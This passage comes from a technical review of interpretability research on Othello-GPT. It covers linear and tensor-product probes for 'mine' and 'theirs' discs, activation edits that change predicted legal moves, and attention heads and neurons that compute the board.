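and applies a softmax over the three labels, as an ordinary probe does. For any fixed square and label, the score is still a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in $x$, so this is a linear probe. The only difference is that the 192 directions have to share their parts.

Two numbers per label turn out to be enough. Adding the same amount to all three scores of a square does not change the softmax, so three labels have only two independent differences. In the trained probe, one axis separates empty squares from full ones, and the other separates mine from theirs. With $d_f = 2$ and $d_r = 52$, the probe reaches 99% accuracy at layer 7 of 8, about the same as ordinary linear probes. It has

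$$64 \cdot 52 + 3 \cdot 2 + 52 \cdot 2 \cdot 512 = 56{,}582$$

parameters, compared with $192 \cdot 512 = 98{,}304$.

The reduction in parameters is smaller than these totals suggest. An ordinary linear probe has three directions per square but needs only two, for the same reason that two numbers per label are enough. Without the spare direction, it would have $128 \cdot 512 = 65{,}536$ parameters, and the tensor product probe would have about 14% fewer, not 42%. The factorisation also shows nothing when $d_r = 64$, because every square can then have its own axis and, as Lee and colleagues explain, the probe is just the ordinary one rewritten. The interesting case is $d_r < 64$, where the squares have to share axes.

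Lee and colleagues checked whether any compression of the same size would do as well as their tensor product probe. They compressed the trained linear probes with singular value decomposition, keeping only the most important directions. With 80 directions, which takes about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, accuracy was 85%. Recovering 99% accuracy required 120 directions. This favours the factorisation, but the comparison is not quite even, because they trained the tensor product probe under its size limit and shrank the linear probes only after training. A linear probe limited to 80 directions from the start of training might have done better than 85%.

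For each square and label, Lee and colleagues multiplied out $r_s$, $f_c$ and $M$ to get a single direction in activation space, and compared it with the direction from a separately trained linear probe. The two were almost identical for every square-label pair with $d_r = 64$. They remained very similar with $d_r = 56$, which is too small for a plain copy of the linear probe.

The parts also work for editing. To change square $s$ from an old label to a new one, Lee and colleagues computed

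$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^{\top},$$

converted this change back into a vector of 512 numbers with the pseudo-inverse of $M$ (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none), and added a multiple of it to the stream at the latest move, in every layer. Over 1,000 test positions, they counted the squares that the network wrongly included among or left out of the legal moves of the edited board. The average was close to zero, also when they changed several squares at once. Ordinary linear directions did about equally well, so the edits confirm that the factorised directions affect the predictions but give no reason to prefer them. Lee and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for each test position, which makes low error counts easier to reach than a single fixed strength would.

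The arrangement of the square vectors is more informative. For a square with n neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues found the n other square vectors closest to its own. About 60% of these belonged to real neighbours, and most of the rest to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. Correlations between neighbouring discs might explain this, as they might explain the grid in the original study's probe weights. As a control, Lee and colleagues encoded the same boards with random vectors in place of the network's activations and trained the same kind of probe on them. They then measured how much of the variation in similarity between square vectors depended on the distance between the squares in rows and columns. It was 54% for Othello-GPT, 24% for the random encoding, and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen labels. Correlations between squares therefore produce some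 of the grid that the probe found in Othello-GPT, but less than half of it by this measure.

The extra order may mean that Othello-GPT uses overlapping directions for nearby squares. Baldwin found such an overlap when editing A1 also changed B2, but he could not tell whether it came from the network or the probe. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network computes tensor products or stores squares and labels separately. Their probe can only find a structure that its designers had in mind, and many choices of $r_s$, $f_c$ and $M$ give identical scores.

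### Linear with respect to which labels?

The same activations look linear when pieces are labelled as mine or theirs, but nonlinear when the pieces are labelled as black or white. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A researcher looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation. But Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the neuron could equally be called a linear representation of the relevant quantity. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

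If any choice of labels were allowed, calling a representation linear would mean nothing. Anyone could define a label as "whatever this neuron computes", and the network would represent it linearly by definition. A claim of linearity is informative only if the labels are justified by something other than the fit. Mine and theirs are well justified because the rules of Othello use these terms when stated once for both players, and anyone could have written the labels down before looking at the activations. The same definition also applies to all 64 squares and every layer.

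Othello-GPT evidently has no accurate linear code for colour, since the linear colour probes failed. They would have succeeded if the network had stored both codes, with one direction for "C3 is mine" and another for "C3 is black". Both factors that determine colour can be read from the network's activations, but it has no obvious use for a linear colour code, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

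The original study's main finding, that the model represents the board, therefore still holds, but the relabelling shows that the representation is linear. This makes the represented board much easier to edit. Researchers can change a disc by adding a single vector, whereas the original study used gradient descent through a nonlinear probe to find suitable activations.

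## Editing the internal board to change the predicted moves

A probe can recover the board accurately even if the network doesn't use the board to predict moves. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues imagine a network whose activations have two separate parts, where one part contains the board and the later layers use only the other. Editing the board in such a network would not change its predicted moves.

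In the original study, Li and colleagues gave the network a partial game, chose a square and a new state for it, and altered the activations at the last move until the probe's output matched the new state. Then they let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They did not change the input moves.

### One edit, scored by hand

After F4, White may play D3, F3 or F5. Suppose a researcher turns the disc on E5 from black to white, which changes its label from "theirs" to "mine" because White is about to move. If the network uses the board, it should now predict the legal moves of this position:

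| | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | White may play | White may play | White may play | White may play | White may play |
| **4** | empty | black | black | black | empty |
| **5** | empty | white | white (edited) | empty | empty |

With a white disc on E5, White can flip D4 by playing C3, E4 by playing E3, and F4 by playing G3. D3 and F3 stay legal because of the white disc on D5. F5 becomes illegal because the disc next to it on E5 is now white.

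The edited board has five legal moves, so the test takes the five squares the network rates most probable. The error count is the number of illegal squares among them (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from them (false negatives). A perfect edit scores 0. Without an edit, the network still predicts D3, F3 and F5, and its top five also includes two squares with tiny probabilities. If neither of these two is C3, E3 or G3, there are three false positives and three false negatives, for a count of 6. If both are legal, the count is 2. The baseline, called the null intervention, is the average score of unedited predictions, and an edit must score lower than this to be an improvement.

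Every illegal square among the top N takes the place of a legal one, so the number of errors in a single case is always even. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of cases contained any.

The error count is lenient because it takes the number of legal moves as given and ignores how much probability each one gets. In Nanda's early edits, newly legal moves tended to get less probability than moves that had been legal all along. In an example he gives, a move's probability rises from about 0.002%, a typical value for an illegal move, to about 1.8%, while ordinary legal moves get about 13.5% (log probabilities of −11, −4 and −2). This would still count as a complete success as long as no illegal move ranked higher. Li and colleagues also measured how far the predicted probabilities were from an equal split among the legal moves, and found a similar trend.

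### Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe

The probe in the original study was nonlinear, so Li and colleagues had no fixed direction for "E5 is white" that they could add to the activations. They used gradient descent instead, the method that also trains the network and the probe. Training a probe adjusts its weights $\theta$, but here Li and colleagues held the weights fixed and adjusted the activations $x$:

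$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\left(p_\theta(x), B'\right)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $B'$ is the edited board, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's output, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is large while the probe still predicts the old content. Repeating the step moves $x$ until the probe predicts the new content.

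The intervention changed only the vector at the last move, beginning at a chosen layer $L_s$. The next block then ran on the edited vector, its output was edited in the same way, and this repeated through layer 8. Starting at layer 4 therefore takes five edits.

One vector encodes all 64 squares, so an edit aimed at E5 could disturb other squares too. To discourage this, Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes elsewhere. If $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the loss for square $r$, and $s$ is the square to be changed, the full loss is

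$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s + \beta \sum_{r \ne s} \mathcal{L}_r.$$

The penalty did not clearly help. Across ten values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.9, the average error count varied between 0.19 and 0.77 without a trend, and it was 0.22 with no penalty. This variation suggests that a difference of a few hundredths between two editing methods means little.

### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues tested their edits on two sets of 1,000 cases, one with positions that legal play can reach and one with positions that it cannot. The E5 edit above would belong in the second set because Black's first move always turns over exactly one disc. The board then has four black discs and one white one, not the three and two that the edit produces.

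Edits starting at layer 4 gave the best results. They averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards, compared with 2.68 for the null intervention, and 0.06 on unreachable boards, compared with 2.59. (Layer 5 is described as the best starting point in an appendix, but its error without the penalty is given there as 0.22, which is higher than 0.12.) The edits changed the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, so most had a smaller effect than the E5 edit, which adds three moves and removes one.

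Unreachable boards are the harder test. An edit to a reachable board could work by moving the activations close to those from a game in which that board occurs, and the network might then repeat the predictions it learned from such games. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network has to compute the legal moves from a combination of discs absent from its training data.

The error was lower on the harder set, which is odd, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. The gap is small in absolute terms. Each wrong guess counts as two errors, so the averages correspond to about 60 wrong guesses in 1,000 reachable cases and 30 in 1,000 unreachable ones.

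### Adding a direction

Nanda was wary of editing with gradient descent because it can produce activations very different from those of normal play, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. The result still convinced him that the probe had found something real, since the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. But he expected that anyone who really understood the representation could edit it by much simpler means.

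Once he had the mine and theirs directions, he could do this. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 that points from "theirs" to "mine" for one square. The dot product $x \cdot v$ measures how strongly the residual stream marks the disc as mine, and Nanda reversed its sign:

$$x' = x - (1+k)\,(x \cdot v)\,v.$$

With $k = 1$, this flips the sign of $x \cdot v$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. His first attempt, at layer 5, worked well with this setting. Later attempts needed other values of $k$, which he varied between 0 and 16. In one case he got good results only by moving the edit to layer 4. Flipping two discs together to make a move illegal had a weaker effect. He examined only individual cases. He suspected that the edits would work better if their size did not depend on $x \cdot v$.

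Nanda and colleagues then tested edits of this kind on 1,000 cases. At every layer they added a multiple of the probe's direction $w_{s,c}$ for square $s$ and label $c$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{s,c}.$$

They pushed the stream towards "mine" to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, and towards "empty" to erase a disc. The original study had not tried erasing discs. For example, after the moves F4 and F3, Black may play C5, D6, E3 or F2, but F2 is legal only because of the white disc on F3. Erasing that disc should remove F2 from the predicted moves and leave the other three.

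The table gives the average error counts from both studies.

| Test | Null intervention | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | |
| Unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| Flipping a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods are about equally good at flipping discs. When erasing discs, vector addition made errors in at most 1% of cases. Erasing is a demanding test because it directly contradicts the input, where F3 is still in the list of moves, and a disc never leaves its square. Baldwin also did the opposite, adding discs to squares that nobody had played, and reports nearly ideal predictions for these edits too.

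Vector addition is also better evidence about the network than gradient descent, which can change all 512 numbers differently for each position. Vector addition uses the same direction for every position, and the researcher chooses only its strength.

### Why later layers restore the old disc

A single edit to the internal board at the last move is often not enough to change the predicted moves, because later blocks can restore the old board. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 to black at layer 5, but the next block undid the change, and the probe at layer 6 detected the old colour again. They repeated the edit at each later layer, and after some rounds the network no longer reversed it.

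The edit changes only the vector at the 20th move, but the attention heads in the next block also read the vectors at the 19 earlier moves. These still contain the information the network needs to work out the true colour of C4. When the heads and the MLP add this information to the edited vector, they can cancel the edit.

Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. They suggest two explanations. Later layers may still use information from before the edit that remains in the residual stream. Alternatively, the network may self-repair, meaning that its later parts change what they do in a way that compensates for a disturbance, which earlier work on language models called the Hydra effect. The error counts can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing what each later block adds with and without the edit could. Those outputs would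 stay roughly the same if the blocks were using the old information, but would change in response to the edit if the network were repairing itself.

Nanda had seen a hint of compensation in his earlier work. The last MLP seemed to lower the score of a certain move, but by less when he altered an earlier part of the network. He suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. A network that stores a fact in only one place will then sometimes lose it, so dropout encourages spare copies and backup routes, which make any edit less reliable.

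### Edits at a single layer

Edits at every layer cannot show where the network uses the board. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, suspected that the original method needed so many layers only because it relied on a nonlinear code for black and white. With a linear probe for mine and theirs, they hoped to edit one layer and leave the rest alone. They replaced the vector $z$ at the last move with

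$$z' = \arg\min_{z^*}\ \mathcal{L}\left(\mathrm{Linear}(z^*),\, s'\right),$$

where $s'$ is the desired board and $\mathrm{Linear}$ is the probe. In words, $z'$ is a vector that the probe reads as $s'$. They found it by gradient descent, since many vectors give the same reading and the probe has no exact inverse.

The researchers' main test changed several squares at once. For example, after F4, the replies F3 and F5 produce boards that differ on four squares (E4, E5, F3 and F5). The researchers gave the network the game ending in one reply, then replaced the vector at one layer so that the probe decoded the board after the other reply. If the network used the board at that layer, its scores for the next move should resemble those it gives when the input contains the other reply.

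Hazineh and colleagues averaged their results over 50 games. They compared cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, before and after the edit. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect at the last two layers, although the linear probe is 99.5% accurate there.

Being able to read the board from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network still uses it there. An edit after layer 7 leaves only one block to turn the changed board into changed moves, and an edit after layer 8 leaves only the unembedding. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for why their own edits failed when they started too late. Starting too early also caused problems, which they attribute to the first layers not yet having a reliable board. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board in the middle layers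 and then uses it to predict moves.

One proposed explanation for the weak effect late in the game is that the network may switch to surface statistics as the number of possible continuations shrinks. Leakage from earlier moves could also explain it, since an edit after 5 moves leaves 4 earlier vectors unchanged, while an edit after 50 leaves 49. Nanda and colleagues edited late positions at every layer and still got low error counts, which fits the leakage explanation better.

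A linear code makes single-layer edits possible, but it does not remove the need for edits at several layers, contrary to the hopes of Chiu and colleagues. Baldwin flipped two discs at layer 4 of his network and got nearly perfect predictions, with the illegal moves gone and the new legal moves equally probable. He had tuned the strength of the vectors for this one example, and his student report has no error counts comparable with those in the table.

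### Could an edit bypass the board?

An edit might change the predictions without any later block reading a board. Whatever a researcher adds to the residual stream stays there unless something cancels it, so part of it goes directly to the unembedding. If $u_m$ is the unembedding's vector for move $m$, adding $\alpha w$ to the stream changes the score of that move directly by

$$\alpha\,(u_m \cdot w),$$

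leaving out the rescaling before the unembedding. The direction for "E5 is mine" might happen to overlap with the output vectors for C3, E3 and G3. In the training games, a disc on E5 affects which moves nearby are legal, so a probe could have picked up some of this correlation. The edit would then raise the right moves in the example above, and the success would say nothing about whether the network uses a board.

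But this direct effect is the same in every position, apart from its overall scale, while the correct change depends on the other squares. Turning E5 white makes C3 legal after F4 because D4 is black. In a position where D4 is already white, the same edit should not affect whether C3 is legal, since there would be no disc to capture between C3 and E5. A fixed push towards C3 would be wrong in that position. To handle both positions, the computation after the edit has to combine the new content of E5 with the contents of other squares. Vector addition averaged 0.10 errors per case over 1,000 cases, which a fixed push for each square could hardly achieve.

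This argument applies less directly to the original edits, because gradient descent fits the change to each position. However, it only adjusts the change so that the probe's output matches the desired contents of the squares. The loss function contains no information about which moves should become legal, so that information had to come from the network.

The results by layer are further evidence that the edits don't work by acting directly on the output scores. If they did, they should work at least as well in the last layers, where fewer blocks remain to interfere. Hazineh and colleagues found no effect in those layers.

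One of Baldwin's failed edits also suggests that editing changes the predicted moves through the internal board. He changed A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves in that position. But the probe showed that B2 had become black as well, and the network gave B4 a low probability. B4 was legal on the board he intended but illegal with B2 black, so the prediction matched the board that the probe found in the activations. This is only one case, but it is hard to explain if the edit acted on the moves directly.

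Baldwin also replaced the whole vector at the last move. He chose a board from a different game and assigned each square a score for empty, mine and theirs, based on the average scores in ordinary positions. He then used the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix $W$ to turn these scores $\ell$ into activations:

$$x' = W^{+}\ell.$$

The new vector contained only what the probe could express about the board, so anything else the network had computed at that position, including any partial list of good moves, was gone. In Baldwin's example, the network still clearly separated the new board's legal moves from the illegal ones, although he had expected incoherent output. The probabilities were uneven, and the board became noisier in later layers, probably because the attention heads kept bringing in information from the real game.

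He repeated this about 28,000 times with pairs of partial games and measured how much probability went to illegal moves. The replacement worked best at layers 4 and 5. When he made it earlier, the network mostly returned to the real board. When he made it later, the new vector lacked information the network needed to find legal moves. This suggests that by then the network has started to compute the moves and stores the intermediate results outside the directions the probe reads. It also explains why the probe can be most accurate at layer 6 of his network even though edits work best earlier.

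Together, these results make it very likely that the network computes its moves from the information that the probes read. Li and colleagues also used their edits to make "latent saliency maps", which show which squares matter for a given prediction.

### Do edits at several layers fit the definition of a world model?

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues state what it means for a world model to be causal. Let $z$ be the network's activations at some layer and $f_2$ the rest of the network's computation. As in their definition of a learned world model, $g$ is the probe. Let $h$ pick out the aspect of the output that matters, here the predicted set of legal moves. The board is causal if there is a function $\varphi_2$ from boards to sets of moves such that

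$$h\left(f_2(z)\right) = \varphi_2\left(g(z)\right).$$

For Othello-GPT, $\varphi_2$ is the rules for legal moves. The equation requires the network's final output to give the same moves as applying those rules to the board read by the probe. It could hold during ordinary games just because the network predicts legal moves and the probe is accurate. Edits test the equation on activations that no game produces, and Li and colleagues recommend such tests for establishing causality.

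The definition seems to conflict with the original edits to Othello-GPT. It requires $z$ to include everything that passes from one layer to the next, which in a transformer means the vectors at all positions. The original edits changed only the vector at the last move, and did so at several consecutive layers (five in the most successful setting), so they were not a change to any single $z$. A critic could say that the researchers repeatedly forced the new board on the network without ever showing that the network relies on the board at any particular layer.

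Li and colleagues reply that an edit at one layer fits the definition, even if it changes only the last vector, because a researcher can alter just part of $z$. Such edits had some effect in the original study, but they were weaker because the earlier positions still held the true board and passed it on to later layers. A future method that edits all positions at a single layer might work much better. They describe editing several layers as an ensemble of single-layer edits, each at a different point where the network can be divided in two. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers read from and write parts of the board on, so the board can be easy to read from one layer even though controlling it requires changes at several.

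The reply fits the evidence well. Li and colleagues detected the restored disc with their own probes, as expected if there were leakage from earlier moves. The single-layer edits by Hazineh and colleagues and by Baldwin also show that the effect does not depend on forcing the board at every layer. However, none of these studies edited all positions at once, so the prediction that doing so would make a single-layer edit as effective as the original method remains untested.

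The 2025 paper also defines a stricter condition, causal completeness, which a world model meets if it determines the whole output, so that $f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z))$. Showing that the predicted moves change when a disc is edited does not establish completeness. That would also require keeping the represented board fixed while changing everything else in the activations, and finding that the predictions stay the same. Baldwin's replacement vectors come closest to such a test, and the resulting probabilities were imperfect. Li and colleagues do not claim completeness for Othello-GPT, and they cite work by Nanda, Hazineh and their colleagues as evidence that the network relies on brittle heuristics as well as its board representation.

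## How attention heads gather the moves and mark the squares

To represent the board after the 20th move, the network needs information about the first 19 moves at the 20th position in the sequence, and only attention heads can move it there. Some researchers have studied the heads' weights, which are the same in every game, while others have measured what each head adds to the residual stream in particular games. The results are clearest for empty squares, because the network only has to detect whether a move to that square is in the list.

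### Which squares are full

Each head compresses the vectors it reads with a fixed value matrix $V_h$ and expands the result with a fixed output matrix $O_h$. If $e_m$ is the embedding of move $m$, head $h$ in the first block adds a multiple of

$$O_h V_h e_m$$

to the stream at later positions, leaving out the rescaling and the position vector. The multiple is the attention weight, which is never negative.

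Nanda and colleagues computed this vector for all 60 moves and compared it with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". A head that marks A4 as played should write roughly the opposite of "A4 is empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions usually have a similarity within 0.1 of zero. This result comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't depend on which games they chose. The published formula takes the maximum over the heads, which for negative numbers would pick the weakest match, but they probably mean the strongest.

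The activations also show that the first attention heads mark which squares are full. A probe tells empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them, before the first MLP. Reaching the lower figure requires almost no knowledge of the game. Someone who knew only the latest move and the move number would be right about 77% of the time by calling nearly every square empty in the first half of the game and full in the second.

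Nanda and colleagues also compared 4,569 partial games that included a chosen move, such as A4, with legal versions in which another move replaced it. They measured how much each head's output changed the probability that A4 was empty. Different heads changed this probability depending on which player had made the move.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note on the same network, traces the signal that a cell is full through individual games. In one game, B3 is the 30th move. One position after that move, most of the signal for B3 comes from head 3 of the first block (counting heads from 1), and two positions after it, most comes from head 4. The same heads did this in the other games the author checked. For moves further back, the author infers a similar route from the weights and attention patterns but did not trace it.

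The first MLP does most of the marking at the position where a square has just been played, apparently with a separate neuron for each of the 60 squares. This may explain why the probe, when applied before the MLP, still gets 1.1% of squares wrong, or about 0.7 per board.

Some heads repeat work the network has already done. Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, studied a smaller network trained on a 6×6 board and found a head in the third block that deals almost entirely with D5. If D5 has been played, the head attends to the position of that move and writes "D5 is full". Otherwise, it attends to the first position and writes "D5 is empty". Wong read both rules from the weights. In 200 games, the direction for D5 also accounted for over half of the variation in the head's output. But a probe can already identify empty squares with 99.99% accuracy after the second block's attention heads, so it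 is unclear what this head is for. Wong suggests removing it to see whether anything gets worse.

### Heads that follow one player

Many heads attend to every other move. In the first block, heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to moves an odd number of places back, and heads 4 and 7 to moves an even number back. The last move in the list belongs to the player who has just moved, so an odd number of places back leads to the moves of the player about to move. In the terms used here, heads 1, 3 and 8 follow "mine" and heads 4 and 7 follow "theirs". (Nanda and colleagues use the opposite names for these heads, probably because they name them from the viewpoint of the player who has just moved.)

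Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads in all eight blocks by this pattern. The table gives percentages of the heads in each block, where one head is 12.5%.

| Block | Mine | Theirs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 78.3 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 73.4 |

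Many of the "other" heads in the last two blocks attend only to the first move or to the latest ones. Heads that follow one player are most common in blocks 3 to 6, and the board becomes almost perfectly readable over the same blocks. Heads of this kind also appear in a single-block network.

These heads help explain why the network labels discs as "mine" and "theirs". A head that attends an odd number of places back attends to White's moves when White is about to move and Black's moves when Black is. The same value and output matrices can therefore write "this square is mine" in both cases. A head that always attended to odd-numbered positions would attend to Black's moves instead. The architecture allows this too, because every position has its own vector, so the alternating pattern is learned. If the heads only count positions, this pattern should cause errors after a forfeited turn, because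 every earlier move would then be assigned to the wrong player.

### The flipped direction

The player who placed a disc may no longer own it, so the network also needs to track flips. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which discs the latest move had turned over. Most moves flip only a few discs, so a probe could get high accuracy by always answering "not flipped". They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted flips that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real flips that the probe finds):

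$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the columns of their table line up with the layers as they do for the mine/theirs probes, the scores in percent are:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

To test whether the network uses this information, researchers picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the residual stream. After F4, for example, this should undo the flip of E4, so that White could play C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4, but no longer F3. The intervention averaged 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 for the null intervention.

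The edit removes about 71% of the errors, whereas adding the "mine" and "theirs" directions removed 96% in the earlier test. It also doesn't show that the network uses flips separately from ownership. A disc that has just flipped is always "theirs", so the "flipped" and "theirs" directions may overlap, and subtracting "flipped" might work simply because it makes the disc look less like "theirs".

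### Working out the board in parallel

A program could use the flips to update its board after every move. Let $b_t(s)$ be $+1$ if square $s$ is theirs after move $t$, $-1$ if it is mine and $0$ if it is empty. Let $f_t(s)$ be 1 if move $t$ flips the disc on $s$, and let $n_t(s)$ be 1 if it places a disc there. Otherwise, both are 0. If nobody forfeits a turn, then

$$b_t(s) = -b_{t-1}(s) + 2f_t(s) + n_t(s).$$

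The minus sign is there because the players swap roles after each move. Wong considered a similar update rule and found that linear probes could read the previous board almost as well as the current one. But applying the rule one move at a time would take 31 layers in the 6×6 game, and Wong's network needed only about five to compute the board. Othello-GPT also has too few layers to apply the rule this way, with eight blocks for up to 59 moves. Nanda concluded from his early experiments that the model had finished computing the board by layer 5.

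Applying the equation repeatedly shows how a network could avoid replaying the game:

$$b_t(s) = (-1)^t b_0(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{t} (-1)^{t-k}\left(2f_k(s) + n_k(s)\right).$$

This is a sum over earlier positions, the kind of sum attention computes. Terms from an even number of moves back have a plus sign and those from an odd number back have a minus sign, so each of the two kinds of head could supply the terms of one sign. If the vector at every position contained the correct flips, a single block could compute all the colours at once. The weights could shrink with distance and the latest flip of a disc would still decide the sign, because successive flips alternate between the players.

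However, the flips at each move depend on the board before it, so a network cannot get them all right in its first block. It could start with rough guesses and improve them at every position in parallel, with each block using the previous block's board estimates to work out the flips more accurately. The equation shows only that such a method is possible.

Some evidence suggests that Othello-GPT does something similar. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposes that heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions and that MLPs then apply the latest move. The student found that attention patterns hardly changed from game to game and usually gave less weight to distant moves. The heads therefore compute a weighted sum with nearly the same weights in every game, in which a recent flip has a large influence, rather than searching for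 the last flip of a particular disc. Passing the "flipped" direction through the heads' value and output matrices also had a larger effect on the colour they wrote than passing "mine" or "theirs", which supports this account.

In one game, the stream at position 19 marked D3 as "theirs" after the first block. The attention heads in the second block changed it to "mine", apparently because D3 had flipped three moves earlier, at position 16. That colour was correct before the latest move. The MLP in the same block then marked D3 as flipped and changed it back to "theirs", which was correct for the current board.

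To test how much of the heads' output this explains, the student took 64,000 games and kept only the average activation and the parts of the stream along the mine, theirs and flipped directions. The heads' output from this reduced stream gave the same colour as their real output for 81.8% of discs. With only the flipped direction, agreement was 76.8%. For some squares, layers and positions, it reached 97%. The student calls the account a rough approximation, which seems fair. The test left out the direction for a newly placed disc, so it may slightly understate how much copying explains.

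*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes similar copying in one randomly chosen game. One head carried the information that D2 was "mine" from an earlier move by the same player, and another carried information from the opponent's move.

The first guesses may come directly from the embeddings. In an earlier post on the 6×6 network, Wong compared each move's embedding weights with the mine/theirs directions and found a pattern over the squares that the move might capture. Wong conjectures that later layers refine this guess, for example by ruling out empty squares.

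### One colour circuit, step by step

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a companion to the note on empty squares, traces one colour change through the first two blocks. At the sixth move of a game, just after A4 is played, the probe cannot classify C4 as mine or theirs at layer 1, but correctly classifies it as theirs at layer 2. The author worked backwards from the change and found a simple rule. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are both full, the model pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

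The rule works as follows:

1. The embedding of A4 activates a neuron in the first MLP that detects this move. The embedding and the neuron both push up the input of a second neuron, in the second MLP.
2. Heads 2, 5 and 6 of the first block bring information about B4 from earlier positions. If B4 is full, their signal keeps a third neuron, in the first MLP, switched off. If B4 is empty, the third neuron fires and stops the second neuron from firing.
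3. If the second neuron fires, its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine".

The check on C4 presumably works in a similar way, but the author did not trace it.

The output in step 3 can be read from the weights, while the other steps rest on activations from 50 games. The second neuron fired when A4 was played in 44 of these games, and the six exceptions were exactly the games in which B4 or C4 was empty. In seven of the 44 games, the rule got the colour wrong because at least one of B4 and C4 should have stayed "mine", for instance when A4 captured discs along a different line. Later blocks corrected these mistakes by layer 5.

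Even in the original example, the circuit accounts for only 20–25% of the change at C4. Two other neurons that respond to similar situations contribute about another 30% of what the second MLP adds. The author conjectures that the network builds its board from a great many such rules. Nobody tested the circuit by switching off parts of it, so the evidence shows what each part contributed in these games but not how the network would perform without that part.

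### Causal graphs from attention

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) tried to infer from the attention weights which moves make later moves possible. After F4, for example, White can play F3 only because F4 turned E4 black, but F5 would have been available anyway. A causal graph of the game would therefore have an arrow from F4 to F3 but not to F5.

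They took the attention matrix $A$ of each head in the last block, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. After dividing each row by its diagonal entry, they treated the result as the total influence of each move on later ones. If $D$ is the diagonal part of $A$, the covariance between moves is then

$$C = (D^{-1}A)(D^{-1}A)^{\top}.$$

Using this, they tested whether each pair of moves was still related when other moves were held fixed, and removed the link if it was not. In an example with four moves, the remaining graph matched the game, in which the third move depended on the first and the fourth depended on the first two.

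They also gave each graph a confidence score,

$$R = H_{\text{ind}} - H_{\text{dep}},$$

where the two terms measure how widely the tests' p-values are spread for pairs judged independent and for pairs judged dependent. If the structure is real, the first group should be spread out and the second should cluster near zero, which makes $R$ high.

Rohekar and colleagues applied this to the championship model, using 1,000 random games that differ greatly from its training data. The model's top prediction was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time for the 16th move. Predictions were more often legal when the confidence score was high. Scores for legal and illegal predictions differed by a statistically significant amount in games cut off after 15 to 22 moves. With the raw attention weights alone, the difference was significant only at 20 moves, so the tests that hold other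 moves fixed seem to help distinguish legal from illegal predictions.

These results link attention to errors, but they don't show that the graphs describe how the network computes its moves. Rohekar and colleagues use the last block because it is the last place where information passes between positions. But earlier blocks also pass information this way, and the network's representation of the board is almost complete before the last block. The thesis also found that attention patterns hardly vary between games, which is a problem because the causal graph should change with the moves. However, that finding is from the synthetic model, and the championship model may behave differently.

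Unfamiliar positions might also cause both low confidence and illegal moves. To test whether high-scoring heads matter more, Rohekar and colleagues removed heads from the last block. The model's predictions stayed legal more often without the lowest-scoring heads than without the highest-scoring ones. But the team ranked the heads from all 1,000 games together, so removing the lowest-scoring ones took more heads from games with low confidence, where the model was more likely to fail anyway. Ranking the heads within each game would give a fairer test.

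## Neurons that apply local rules, and the step from board to legal moves

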